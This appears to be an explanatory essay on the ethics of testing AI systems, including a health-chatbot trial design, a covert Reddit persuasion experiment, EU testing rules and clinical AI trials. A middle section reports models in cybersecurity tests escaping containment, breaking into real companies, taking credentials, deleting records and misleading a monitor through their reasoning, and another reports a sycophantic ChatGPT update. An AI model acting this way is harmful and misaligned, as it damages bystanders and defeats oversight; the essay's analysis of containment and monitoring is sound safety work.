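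Pendse and colleagues borrow further protections from actors, therapists and war photographers. A red-teamer could use a separate computer account, so that logging out marks the end of the role, and talk to colleagues afterwards about how the work felt. Managers could vary the assignments and employ support staff who know the job. Confidentiality agreements should allow these conversations, since a person can describe a nightmare without revealing how to break a model. These ideas are plausible but still need testing on red-teamers.

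Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, training in coping, and software that makes disturbing images less likely to stick in memory. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed. Depression can make a workplace seem worse, so this correlation doesn't prove that the culture caused the depression, but it is a reason not to leave the problem to individual workers.

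The work should also be assigned fairly. A red-teamer quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025) described a team that tested for pornography. Men who disliked the task moved to other work or left, and managers gradually replaced them with women, whom they considered more "stable". It is unfair to give the worst material to whoever complains least. Workers should be able to refuse a type of content without losing pay. Volunteers and crowd workers are in a weaker position because they get only the support that organisers choose to provide.

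Automated auditors can do some of the repetitive work of provoking a system. But *Locating Risk* (2025) points out that as machines do more of the routine labelling, people get more of the sensitive and disturbing tasks. The same could happen in red-teaming if people check only the worst replies that machines find.

### Does ethics review delay safety research?

SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report was due. A review board that met once a month might not have discussed a study with human participants by then. Critics of heavy review can fairly argue that protecting 300 volunteers from a small risk may expose a million users to an untested product.

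In a survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers rated ethics compliance at only 1.0 out of 4 as a barrier to studies with people, well below lack of time. Technical researchers rated it at 1.6, and those who study AI's social effects rated it at 0.67. Researchers who study social effects do more research with people, so ethics review may look harder to people with less experience of it. But the reported lack of time may partly reflect waiting for approval, which one interviewee said could disrupt a project's continuity.

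The Common Rule already allows faster review. One experienced board member can approve some kinds of minimal-risk research and minor changes to approved studies, although only the full board can reject a study. A company could get approval for a standing protocol with fixed tasks, safeguards and stopping rules, then submit each new model as a change. A model that replies slightly faster would be a minor change, but one that starts messaging lonely patients at night would need a full review. Large trials can take a year to prepare, so a few weeks of review can run alongside the other work.

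### A protocol for one study

Suppose the health company wants to know whether a warmer version of its chatbot makes patients dependent and leads them to put off seeing a doctor. It tests the warm version and a neutral one on simulated patients, then on 20 volunteers for a week. If neither test reveals a serious problem, it randomly assigns 400 adult patients to one version or the other for eight weeks. An independent board approves the plan, which includes these protections:

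| Risk | Protection | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|
| A patient ignores a serious symptom | A nurse reads flagged conversations within the hour and phones the patient | The trial can't show what happens when nobody steps in |
| A patient becomes dependent | Weekly questionnaires, and an outside statistician who compares the arms every two weeks | The questions may make patients more aware of their habits, and stopping early hides the full effect |
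| The company hides the study's exact purpose | Patients agree beforehand to learn it only at the end, but hear about all the known risks | Some guess the purpose and change their behaviour |
| Patients feel obliged to join | Someone other than their own doctor recruits them, and they keep each week's payment if they leave | Those who stay may be unusually satisfied |
| Strangers read private messages | Only a small team has access, and it removes names before analysis | Patients may hold back their most personal worries |
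| The chatbot worsens a severe mental illness | Clinicians screen out people in acute crisis and arrange help for them | The trial leaves out some of those most at risk |

At the end of the study, the company explains its purpose and tells patients which version they had. It lets them use the neutral version for another month so that nobody suddenly loses a daily companion. It then asks again about their attachment to the chatbot and any medical visits they put off.

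The screening could have a large effect on the result. Suppose it excludes 3% of the chatbot's future users, and that 20% of them would come to serious harm, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The trial would find a rate of about 0.5%, but the rate after release would be

0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 20% = 1.1%

More than half of the people harmed would come from the group the trial left out, so the company should not give these patients the warm version until a closely supervised clinical trial has included them.

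## What protects people who never agreed to be part of a test?

The patients in the health company's trial have read a consent form and can leave whenever they like. A test can also affect people who have never heard of it. Researchers may experiment on them in secret, a supposedly sealed simulation may turn out to be connected to the outside world, or a company may try a new version of its product on its customers.

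### The secret experiment on Reddit

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone on the forum, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

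Their 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. iAfrica reports that, according to a draft of the findings, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's.

Some comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Administrata reports that, for some replies, another language model guessed the poster's age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

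The project had a preregistered plan and approval from the university's ethics committee (Dataconomy, 2025). The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said they had checked the comments for harmful content before posting them. The argument for realism has some force, because a propagandist wouldn't ask for consent, and people who know that a stranger may be a machine will probably argue differently. The researchers wrote that no user had suggested the comments might come from AI, which they couldn't have learned from a study with full disclosure.

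But the researchers had other ways to study persuasion. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A downloaded copy can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. To find that out, the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission and recruited members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI. Those members would have been somewhat more suspicious than usual, but that seems better than deceiving a whole forum.

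The check for harmful content also let through the false claims of sexual assault. Someone who had survived an assault might have confided in one of these accounts, believing its owner had survived one too. The invented identities also weaken the result, because people may have awarded some of the deltas for the life story rather than the argument.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They then told the forum's 3.8 million members and complained to the university (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Reddit said it was considering legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. Other scientists therefore can't properly check the results for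 which the users were deceived.

### Simulations that reached real companies

Simulated tests can affect outsiders, even though nothing in them is meant to be real. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models from the other three companies were doing exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. The environment should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

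| Model | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data and login details from a company, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security firm's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's application |
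| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Reportedly altered another company's internal systems |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems, reportedly without retrieving any information |

The account of Meta's model comes from *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta has promised a full retrospective. The statement that Gemini took nothing comes from *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

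Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The search missed a set of records in which Anthropic later found the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

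The people affected found out late. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and Irregular says it told the developers in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) says that Google confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, after a newspaper report. Google says it contacted the affected companies. Customers whose records were in a company's database depend on that company to tell them.

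### Was the environment or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because it had told the models they had no internet access. It partly withdrew this explanation in September, and now believes the models were also reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue with the task.

Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued to attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

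The internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the first result may have been luck. Sabin reports that Gemini also stopped once it identified the companies it had reached as real. Outsiders should not have to rely on a model stopping itself, because it may already have done damage by then.

Newer models may be safer. In a simulation of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour in a real system could be better or worse.

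### Protecting outsiders from a test

Containment has to be the main protection for these bystanders. They can't be asked for consent, because nobody knows in advance who they will be, and an ethics review board is unlikely to see a cybersecurity test that has no human participants.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and then resumed them under new rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must seal the environment by default and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model that can't complete a task may look for a way outside it. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

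Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case the second statement would be wrong, which would give the model a reason to believe that everything it finds online is fake.

The monitor has to be hard to mislead. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built them afterwards, so this doesn't show how well they would catch a different kind of accident.

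In some of the incidents, including those at Google, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Testers can avoid this by using internet addresses reserved for testing, which nobody can register. They could also give the model a way to end the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

Some tests need a live internet connection. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. In such tests, clear limits and live monitoring have to replace isolation, and it may be safer not to run the test at all.

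Responsibility was also unclear. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. These rules would be useful even though the companies have already made changes, because another testing firm may not have learned from Irregular's mistakes. Victims would benefit most from a disclosure deadline, because they can't change a stolen password until they know it was stolen.

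The health company should likewise fill its imitation booking system with invented patients, give them phone numbers that can't reach anyone, and run the test on a computer that can't connect to the clinic's systems. That way, no real patient loses an appointment if the chatbot cancels one during the test.

### Customers in an experiment

Companies also test new versions on people who simply use the product. Besides random A/B tests, they use staged releases, in which a small share of users gets the new version first and more users get it if nothing goes wrong.

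Suppose the health company has a million users, and a fault in its new chatbot would put one user in 20,000 in danger during the first week. If everyone gets the new version at once, about 50 people will be in danger. If only 1% get it, there is a 39% chance that at least one person will be in danger. Expanding to 10% in the second week would almost certainly expose the fault, and would put about five people in danger instead of 50.

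This works only if the company notices the harm. A patient who wrongly stays at home may leave no trace in the logs, and a growing dependence on the chatbot wouldn't be visible within a week. The first users also take a risk for everyone else. The company could ask for volunteers, but volunteers might be more confident with technology than the patients who would struggle most.

Randomly assigning users to different versions isn't necessarily worse for them than releasing one version to everyone. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This objection is hard to justify if nobody knows which policy is better, since imposing one on everybody exposes more people to a possible mistake and teaches the company less. But this defence applies only when both versions would be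 acceptable to release, so a company that suspects one version makes users dependent can't justify that version by giving it to only half of them.

An A/B test can also lead the company to choose a harmful version. If it keeps whichever chatbot people use more, it may choose the one that lonely patients find hardest to stop using. The test should therefore measure harm from the start.

Most terms of service allow such testing in general language, but few people read them. The company could explain its tests on the first screen and let patients choose the older version. It could require individual consent and independent review only for tests that might affect someone's health, mood or beliefs, and not for minor changes such as moving a button.

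### When is a release an experiment?

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to readily judge its benefits and risks. By this definition, the first release of a health chatbot is an experiment even without random assignment or data collection, though a company that collects no data learns less from exposing people to the risks.

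Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, based on familiar principles of medical ethics. These are some of them, applied to the chatbot:

| Condition | What it could mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Simulations, replays and a supervised trial come first |
| The experiment contains the risks and grows gradually | A small release, with no power to cancel bookings |
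| Someone monitors the results while protecting privacy | Clinicians review a sample of conversations, and patients know this |
| The organisers are able and willing to stop | The advice line stays open, and a named doctor can switch the chatbot off |
| People know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw | Patients help set the stopping rules and can choose the advice line |
| Vulnerable people stay out or get extra protection | Patients in crisis go straight to a clinician |
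| Harm is reversible, or people receive compensation | The company restores lost appointments and pays for injuries |

The conditions don't require individual consent from everyone affected, which would be impossible for a technology that also affects non-users. They compensate partly by requiring approval from a democratically legitimate body, and few chatbot releases have had such approval.

The list is more useful for finding weaknesses than for reaching a verdict, because it doesn't settle how much benefit would justify a risk or how small a first release has to be. But some decisions clearly fall short on it, such as publishing a model's weights, because the company can't stop the experiment afterward.

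### Europe's rules on real-world testing

The European Union comes closer to the public approval that van de Poel wants. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act sets conditions for testing "high-risk" AI systems in the real world before they go on the market. These include systems used in hiring or border control. The health chatbot could count as high-risk if it sorts emergency patients or qualifies as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

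The company has to submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This keeps an overworked office from delaying a test indefinitely, but a risky test could begin without anyone having read the plan. The article leaves any separate requirement for ethics review in place.

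A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. The company must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under the applicable law.

The EU AI Act's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires participants to consent freely before a test begins. They must receive clear information about the test's purpose, conditions, length and possible inconvenience, and about how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded.

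Law enforcement is exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards. But people can't withdraw from a test they don't know about, or complain if it harms them, so this protection depends heavily on inspections by the authority.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A clinic can restore a cancelled appointment if it notices in time, but it can't reverse advice a patient has already followed. The company would therefore need a nurse to check urgent advice before the patient sees it.

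The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, widened Article 60 of the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. Article 60 had covered only the sensitive uses listed in one annex of the act. It now also covers AI in some products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, although those laws' rules on testing still apply.

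The amendments also added Article 60a to the EU AI Act, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in a further group of products, including cars and aircraft. Any state that does so must adopt a framework that includes most of Article 60's protections, such as consent, the time limit and the right to withdraw. The company and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence doesn't appear to count as approval.

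However, Article 60a doesn't carry over the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible. The reason is practical, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake after a collision. The framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, but each state will decide what replaces reversibility.

Even the stricter rules don't fully protect bystanders. The act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the test, so a patient whose appointment the chatbot gives to someone else may never have been asked for consent. The rules also wouldn't have covered most of the cases described above. The Reddit bots were not obviously a high-risk system, and the cybersecurity exercises were meant to be simulations. A staged release to ordinary customers usually comes after the product has gone on the market, when Article 60 no longer applies.

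### Who else is in the old conversations?

Replaying old conversations to test an AI system can't expose anyone to bad advice, but it can invade patients' privacy, because the details in a conversation may identify a patient even without a name. European data protection law still treats a conversation with no names in it as personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person.

Conversations also contain information about people who never used the chatbot. A patient may describe her sister's miscarriage or her son's drug problem. She can agree to the reuse of her own words, but her sister and son have had no say. Public collections such as WildChat have the same problem.

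Besides removing identifying details, the health company could delete the copies after a fixed period and let patients opt out. Software could grade most replies, so that staff read only the few they need to check. The company should also promise not to use the copies for advertising or any other new purpose.

These protections can make the forecast less accurate, because people with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to opt out. Suppose 30% of patients opt out, and the new chatbot gives dangerous replies to 20 in every 100,000 of their messages and 10 in every 100,000 of everyone else's. The replay would predict a rate of 10 per 100,000, while the real rate would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. The company should accept this error and allow for it, because secretly including these patients would break a promise and make the forecast only slightly more accurate.

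### Shadow testing

In a shadow test, a new system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. For example, patients write to a clinic's advice line, and a nurse answers them as usual. A chatbot receives the same messages and writes its own replies to a file. Doctors later compare its replies with the nurse's.

A shadow test uses today's cases rather than last month's, so it can show how the chatbot performs during a sudden flu outbreak or when a thousand messages arrive at once. The patients still get the nurse's advice, but they should know that a chatbot is also reading their messages, since the risk to their privacy is the same as if it had replied.

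The company has to make sure the output goes unused. A shadow chatbot with a working connection to the booking system could cancel an appointment even though no patient sees its replies. The chatbot should be able to read the records it needs but not change them.

The test can't show how people would respond to the chatbot. A patient might misunderstand its advice, or tell it something too embarrassing to tell a nurse. The conversation also follows the nurse's questions. If the nurse asks whether the pain spreads to the left arm, the chatbot gets the answer in the next message and may recommend an ambulance, even if it wouldn't have asked.

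It also cannot show how well the nurse and the chatbot would work together. If nurses later use the chatbot's replies as drafts, they might correct nearly all of the mistakes, or automation bias might lead them to leave many in.

Outcomes can also be hard to interpret when the chatbot and the nurse disagree. If the chatbot recommends staying at home but the nurse sends the patient to hospital, where doctors find a heart attack, the chatbot was clearly wrong. But if they recommend different treatments and the patient recovers on the nurse's, the outcome doesn't show what effect the chatbot's treatment would have had.

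A disagreement can also create a duty to act. If the chatbot flags a possible stroke that the nurse has missed, leaving the warning until the study ends would keep the chatbot from affecting care, but the patient could die. A doctor should review urgent disagreements straight away and phone the patient when necessary. The company should record each of these calls, because the chatbot has then affected the patient's care and the case is no longer a pure shadow test.

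## How often have pre-release tests foreseen real harm?

By the time the health company releases its chatbot, it may have results from simulated patients, replayed conversations, a supervised trial and a shadow test. Nobody can give a percentage for how often results like these have predicted harm, because developers have rarely published predictions precise enough to check.

### What would count as a correct prediction?

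A developer has to record its prediction before release and make it specific enough to turn out wrong. "The remaining risk is low" is too vague. "The chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 conversations in its first three months" is specific enough. Someone then has to measure the same thing in the same way after release and sort every prediction into one of four groups:

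| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Test predicted harm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Test predicted no harm** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

Judging how well a test predicts harm requires counting its correct warnings, false alarms, missed harms and correct all-clears. Suppose a company releases 20 updates and three cause harm. A tester who warned about all 20 would have foreseen every harm but wouldn't have helped the company decide what to release. A tester who never warned about anything would have been no more helpful, despite being right 85% of the time.

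Measurements after release can miss harm too. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) allowed for this when they evaluated a German chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. Software sorted all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. The researchers also checked a sample of those it had passed as adequate.

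The health company could do the same. Suppose its software flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and doctors confirm that 60 of them were harmful. If the doctors also read 500 of the other 9,500 and find two harmful ones, the company should expect about 38 among all 9,500. Without the extra check, its count would have left out more than a third of the harmful conversations.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 models come closest to meeting these standards, but they cover misbehaviour in OpenAI's private logs, not harm to users, and those for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change. No other major release since 2025 appears to have come with numerical forecasts that the developer later checked in public. Experts recorded predictions for the Active Site trial in advance, but they were predicting the result of an experiment.

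### Why the record is thin

When a test works, the harm it predicts may never happen. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses an AI tool called AI Consult to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. Before the current version was released, testers found that acknowledging one urgent warning could set off a series of others. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that engineers fixed this before release, so it won't appear in any count of problems after release.

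Leaving out faults that were found and fixed before release can make tests look much worse than they are. Suppose tests find 10 of a chatbot's 12 faults and the company fixes nine of them before release. Of the three faults that remain, the tests had found one. Someone who looked only at the released chatbot would conclude that the tests find a third of faults, when they found five-sixths.

False alarms are even harder to count. If a company cancels a release because of a warning, nobody learns whether the release would have done harm. The company could find out by releasing some of the versions that failed testing, but it couldn't justify that if the warnings were serious.

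Many harms also go unreported. A patient who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and if he dies, his family may not know he asked a chatbot. The developer has the conversation and the hospital has the medical record, but outside researchers can rarely see either, let alone link them.

Researchers have also mostly studied easier questions. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health. In 83% of them, researchers tested prompts without human participants, and only three were controlled trials.

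### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

The best-documented failure of pre-release testing involved an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

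The offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for either.

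OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped to cause the problem. A more flattering model could therefore do better on the test.

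The testers were uneasy about the update but didn't predict sycophancy, so their unease doesn't count as a correct prediction. OpenAI also hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If half of all updates make them uneasy, their unease before this one was weak evidence of a problem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

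OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes. By 2026, it was forecasting how often its models would encourage emotional reliance, one of the harms it had overlooked, but it still couldn't do so accurately.

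Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of people the update harmed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, and that nobody outside the company knows how often. Much of what the public knows comes from journalists. A newspaper article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode. Reporting like this can show that a harm is real and serious, but not how common it is or how much of it one update caused.

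### From written cases to real clinics

In the Oxford trial, chatbots alone did much better on written medical cases than people using the chatbots did. Researchers have studied AI Consult and similar models at several stages, from written cases to patients' recovery, which allows a longer comparison. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice.

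Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five AI models with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. Experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The doctors averaged 2.86 for following medical guidelines, while the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also scored higher on safety. But most of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, so the gap might be smaller with senior doctors at their normal work.

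Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult itself in 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of its clinicians. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the reviewers saw only written records and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it.

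The benefit was smaller in the first month, when treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could easily be chance. The tool had become slow because so many clinicians were using it at once, a problem that testing had not revealed. Clinicians with the tool also left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. A written case couldn't have revealed either problem. Penda then made the tool faster and coached its staff to use it.

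The studies also measured whether patients got better. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered, and their answers may be a poor guide to the quality of care, since patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for more treatment.

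*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter trial with 9,691 patients. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm.

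The tool improved diagnoses and treatment plans, as one would expect from the written cases. But clinicians often didn't act on its advice. The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 195.

Most primary-care patients also recover whatever their clinician does, which makes a benefit hard to detect. If treatment errors cause half of all treatment failures and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.87%. A trial would need about 176,000 patients per arm to detect that change reliably, but this trial had fewer than 5,000 per arm.

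Harmful advice has also been hard to measure because reviews of the same tool can reach different results. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random uses of an earlier version of the tool and judged none of its advice unsafe, which helped persuade Penda to develop it further. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of doctors examined 1,469 uses of the same version and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Clinicians had adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 cases, although follow-up reviews found no patient who had been hurt.

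If 7.8% of uses contained harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would include none only about once in 3,000 tries. The two groups must therefore have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of use. The panel considered only 2.5% of the recommendations a major concern. If Penda's staff would have objected only to those, they had about an 8% chance of finding none. A company that wants to check its predictions after release needs to define "harmful" in advance and have the same people, or people with the same training, judge both sets of cases.

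AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, also lost some of its advantage when it moved from actors to patients. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE and primary-care doctors interviewed actors by text in 149 scenarios, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version with 100 patients who had urgent-care appointments in Boston. Reviewers rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses about equally good, but rated the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

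In the clinic, the doctors could examine most patients in person and read AMIE's conversation beforehand. The first study, which used actors, had limited them to text, which isn't how they usually work. The actors may therefore have been realistic enough, and that study's comparison with doctors may have been misleading.

Similar gaps between tests and real use appear elsewhere in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested a mental-health AI on published safety tests and then audited 20,000 real conversations. It warns that simulated tests may misjudge a system's safety in use. Some of these tests have also become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, since every GPT-5 model scored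 close to the maximum on one of them.

Overall, written cases have been a reasonable guide to whether a model can give sound advice. They have been much less useful for predicting whether clinicians will follow that advice, and there is little evidence that they predict whether patients will recover.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the health company has a test that flags 90% of harmful behaviours and 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of the behaviours it examines are harmful, the share of its alarms that are right is

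(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

Among 1,000 behaviours, 50 are harmful and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about a third of its alarms are correct. If only 0.5% of behaviours were harmful, about 4% of the alarms would be correct, even though the test would distinguish harmful behaviours from harmless ones just as well.

The company can improve on this by checking each flagged behaviour with a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests' errors are independent, 81% of the behaviours that both flag will be harmful. But the share of harmful behaviours missed rises from 10% to 19%, because the second test misses some that the first one caught.

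The usefulness of AI Consult's warnings depended on the type of decision. Korom and colleagues compared the colour of the tool's last signal in each visit with outside doctors' judgement. The doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal about the diagnosis and in about 21% of those that ended with a green one. For the choice of medical tests, they found errors in 29% of the red cases and 31% of the green ones, so the colour was of no use to clinicians there. However, the doctors often disagreed about what was an error, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been right.

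If a third of a test's warnings prove correct, each one may well be worth investigating when that takes an afternoon. Whether a warning is enough to delay a release depends on what would be lost by the delay.

### How much evidence should a release need?

Let *p* be the probability that a new version is harmful, *H* the harm it would do before the company withdrew it, and *D* the harm that patients would suffer if the company delayed a good version. Releasing the new version has an expected cost of *pH*, and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The company should therefore wait if

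*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose an alarm has raised *p* to 32%. A harmful version of the chatbot would injure five patients a day, and delaying a good one would allow 30 injuries it could have prevented. If the company would take four days to notice the problem and withdraw the chatbot, *H* is 20 and it should wait only if *p* is above 60%. Since *p* is 32%, it can go ahead. If noticing and withdrawing would take 60 days, *H* is 300 and the threshold falls to 9%, so the company should wait, even though the evidence of harm is the same.

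By this reasoning, OpenAI should probably have delayed its GPT-4o update. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by waiting a few weeks (a low *D*). The possible harm was large, even over a few days, because so many people used ChatGPT (a high *H*). The testers' unease was weak evidence, but under these conditions it could have been reason enough to wait.

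OpenAI was also lucky that the fault was easy to notice. If a chatbot slowly made people dependent on it, the problem might go unnoticed for months. A company that publishes a model's weights can't limit *H* by withdrawing the model, so it needs much stronger evidence of safety before release.

A company can reduce *H* by starting with a small group. Brodeur and colleagues tried AMIE with ten patients, then paused as planned while staff read every transcript. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

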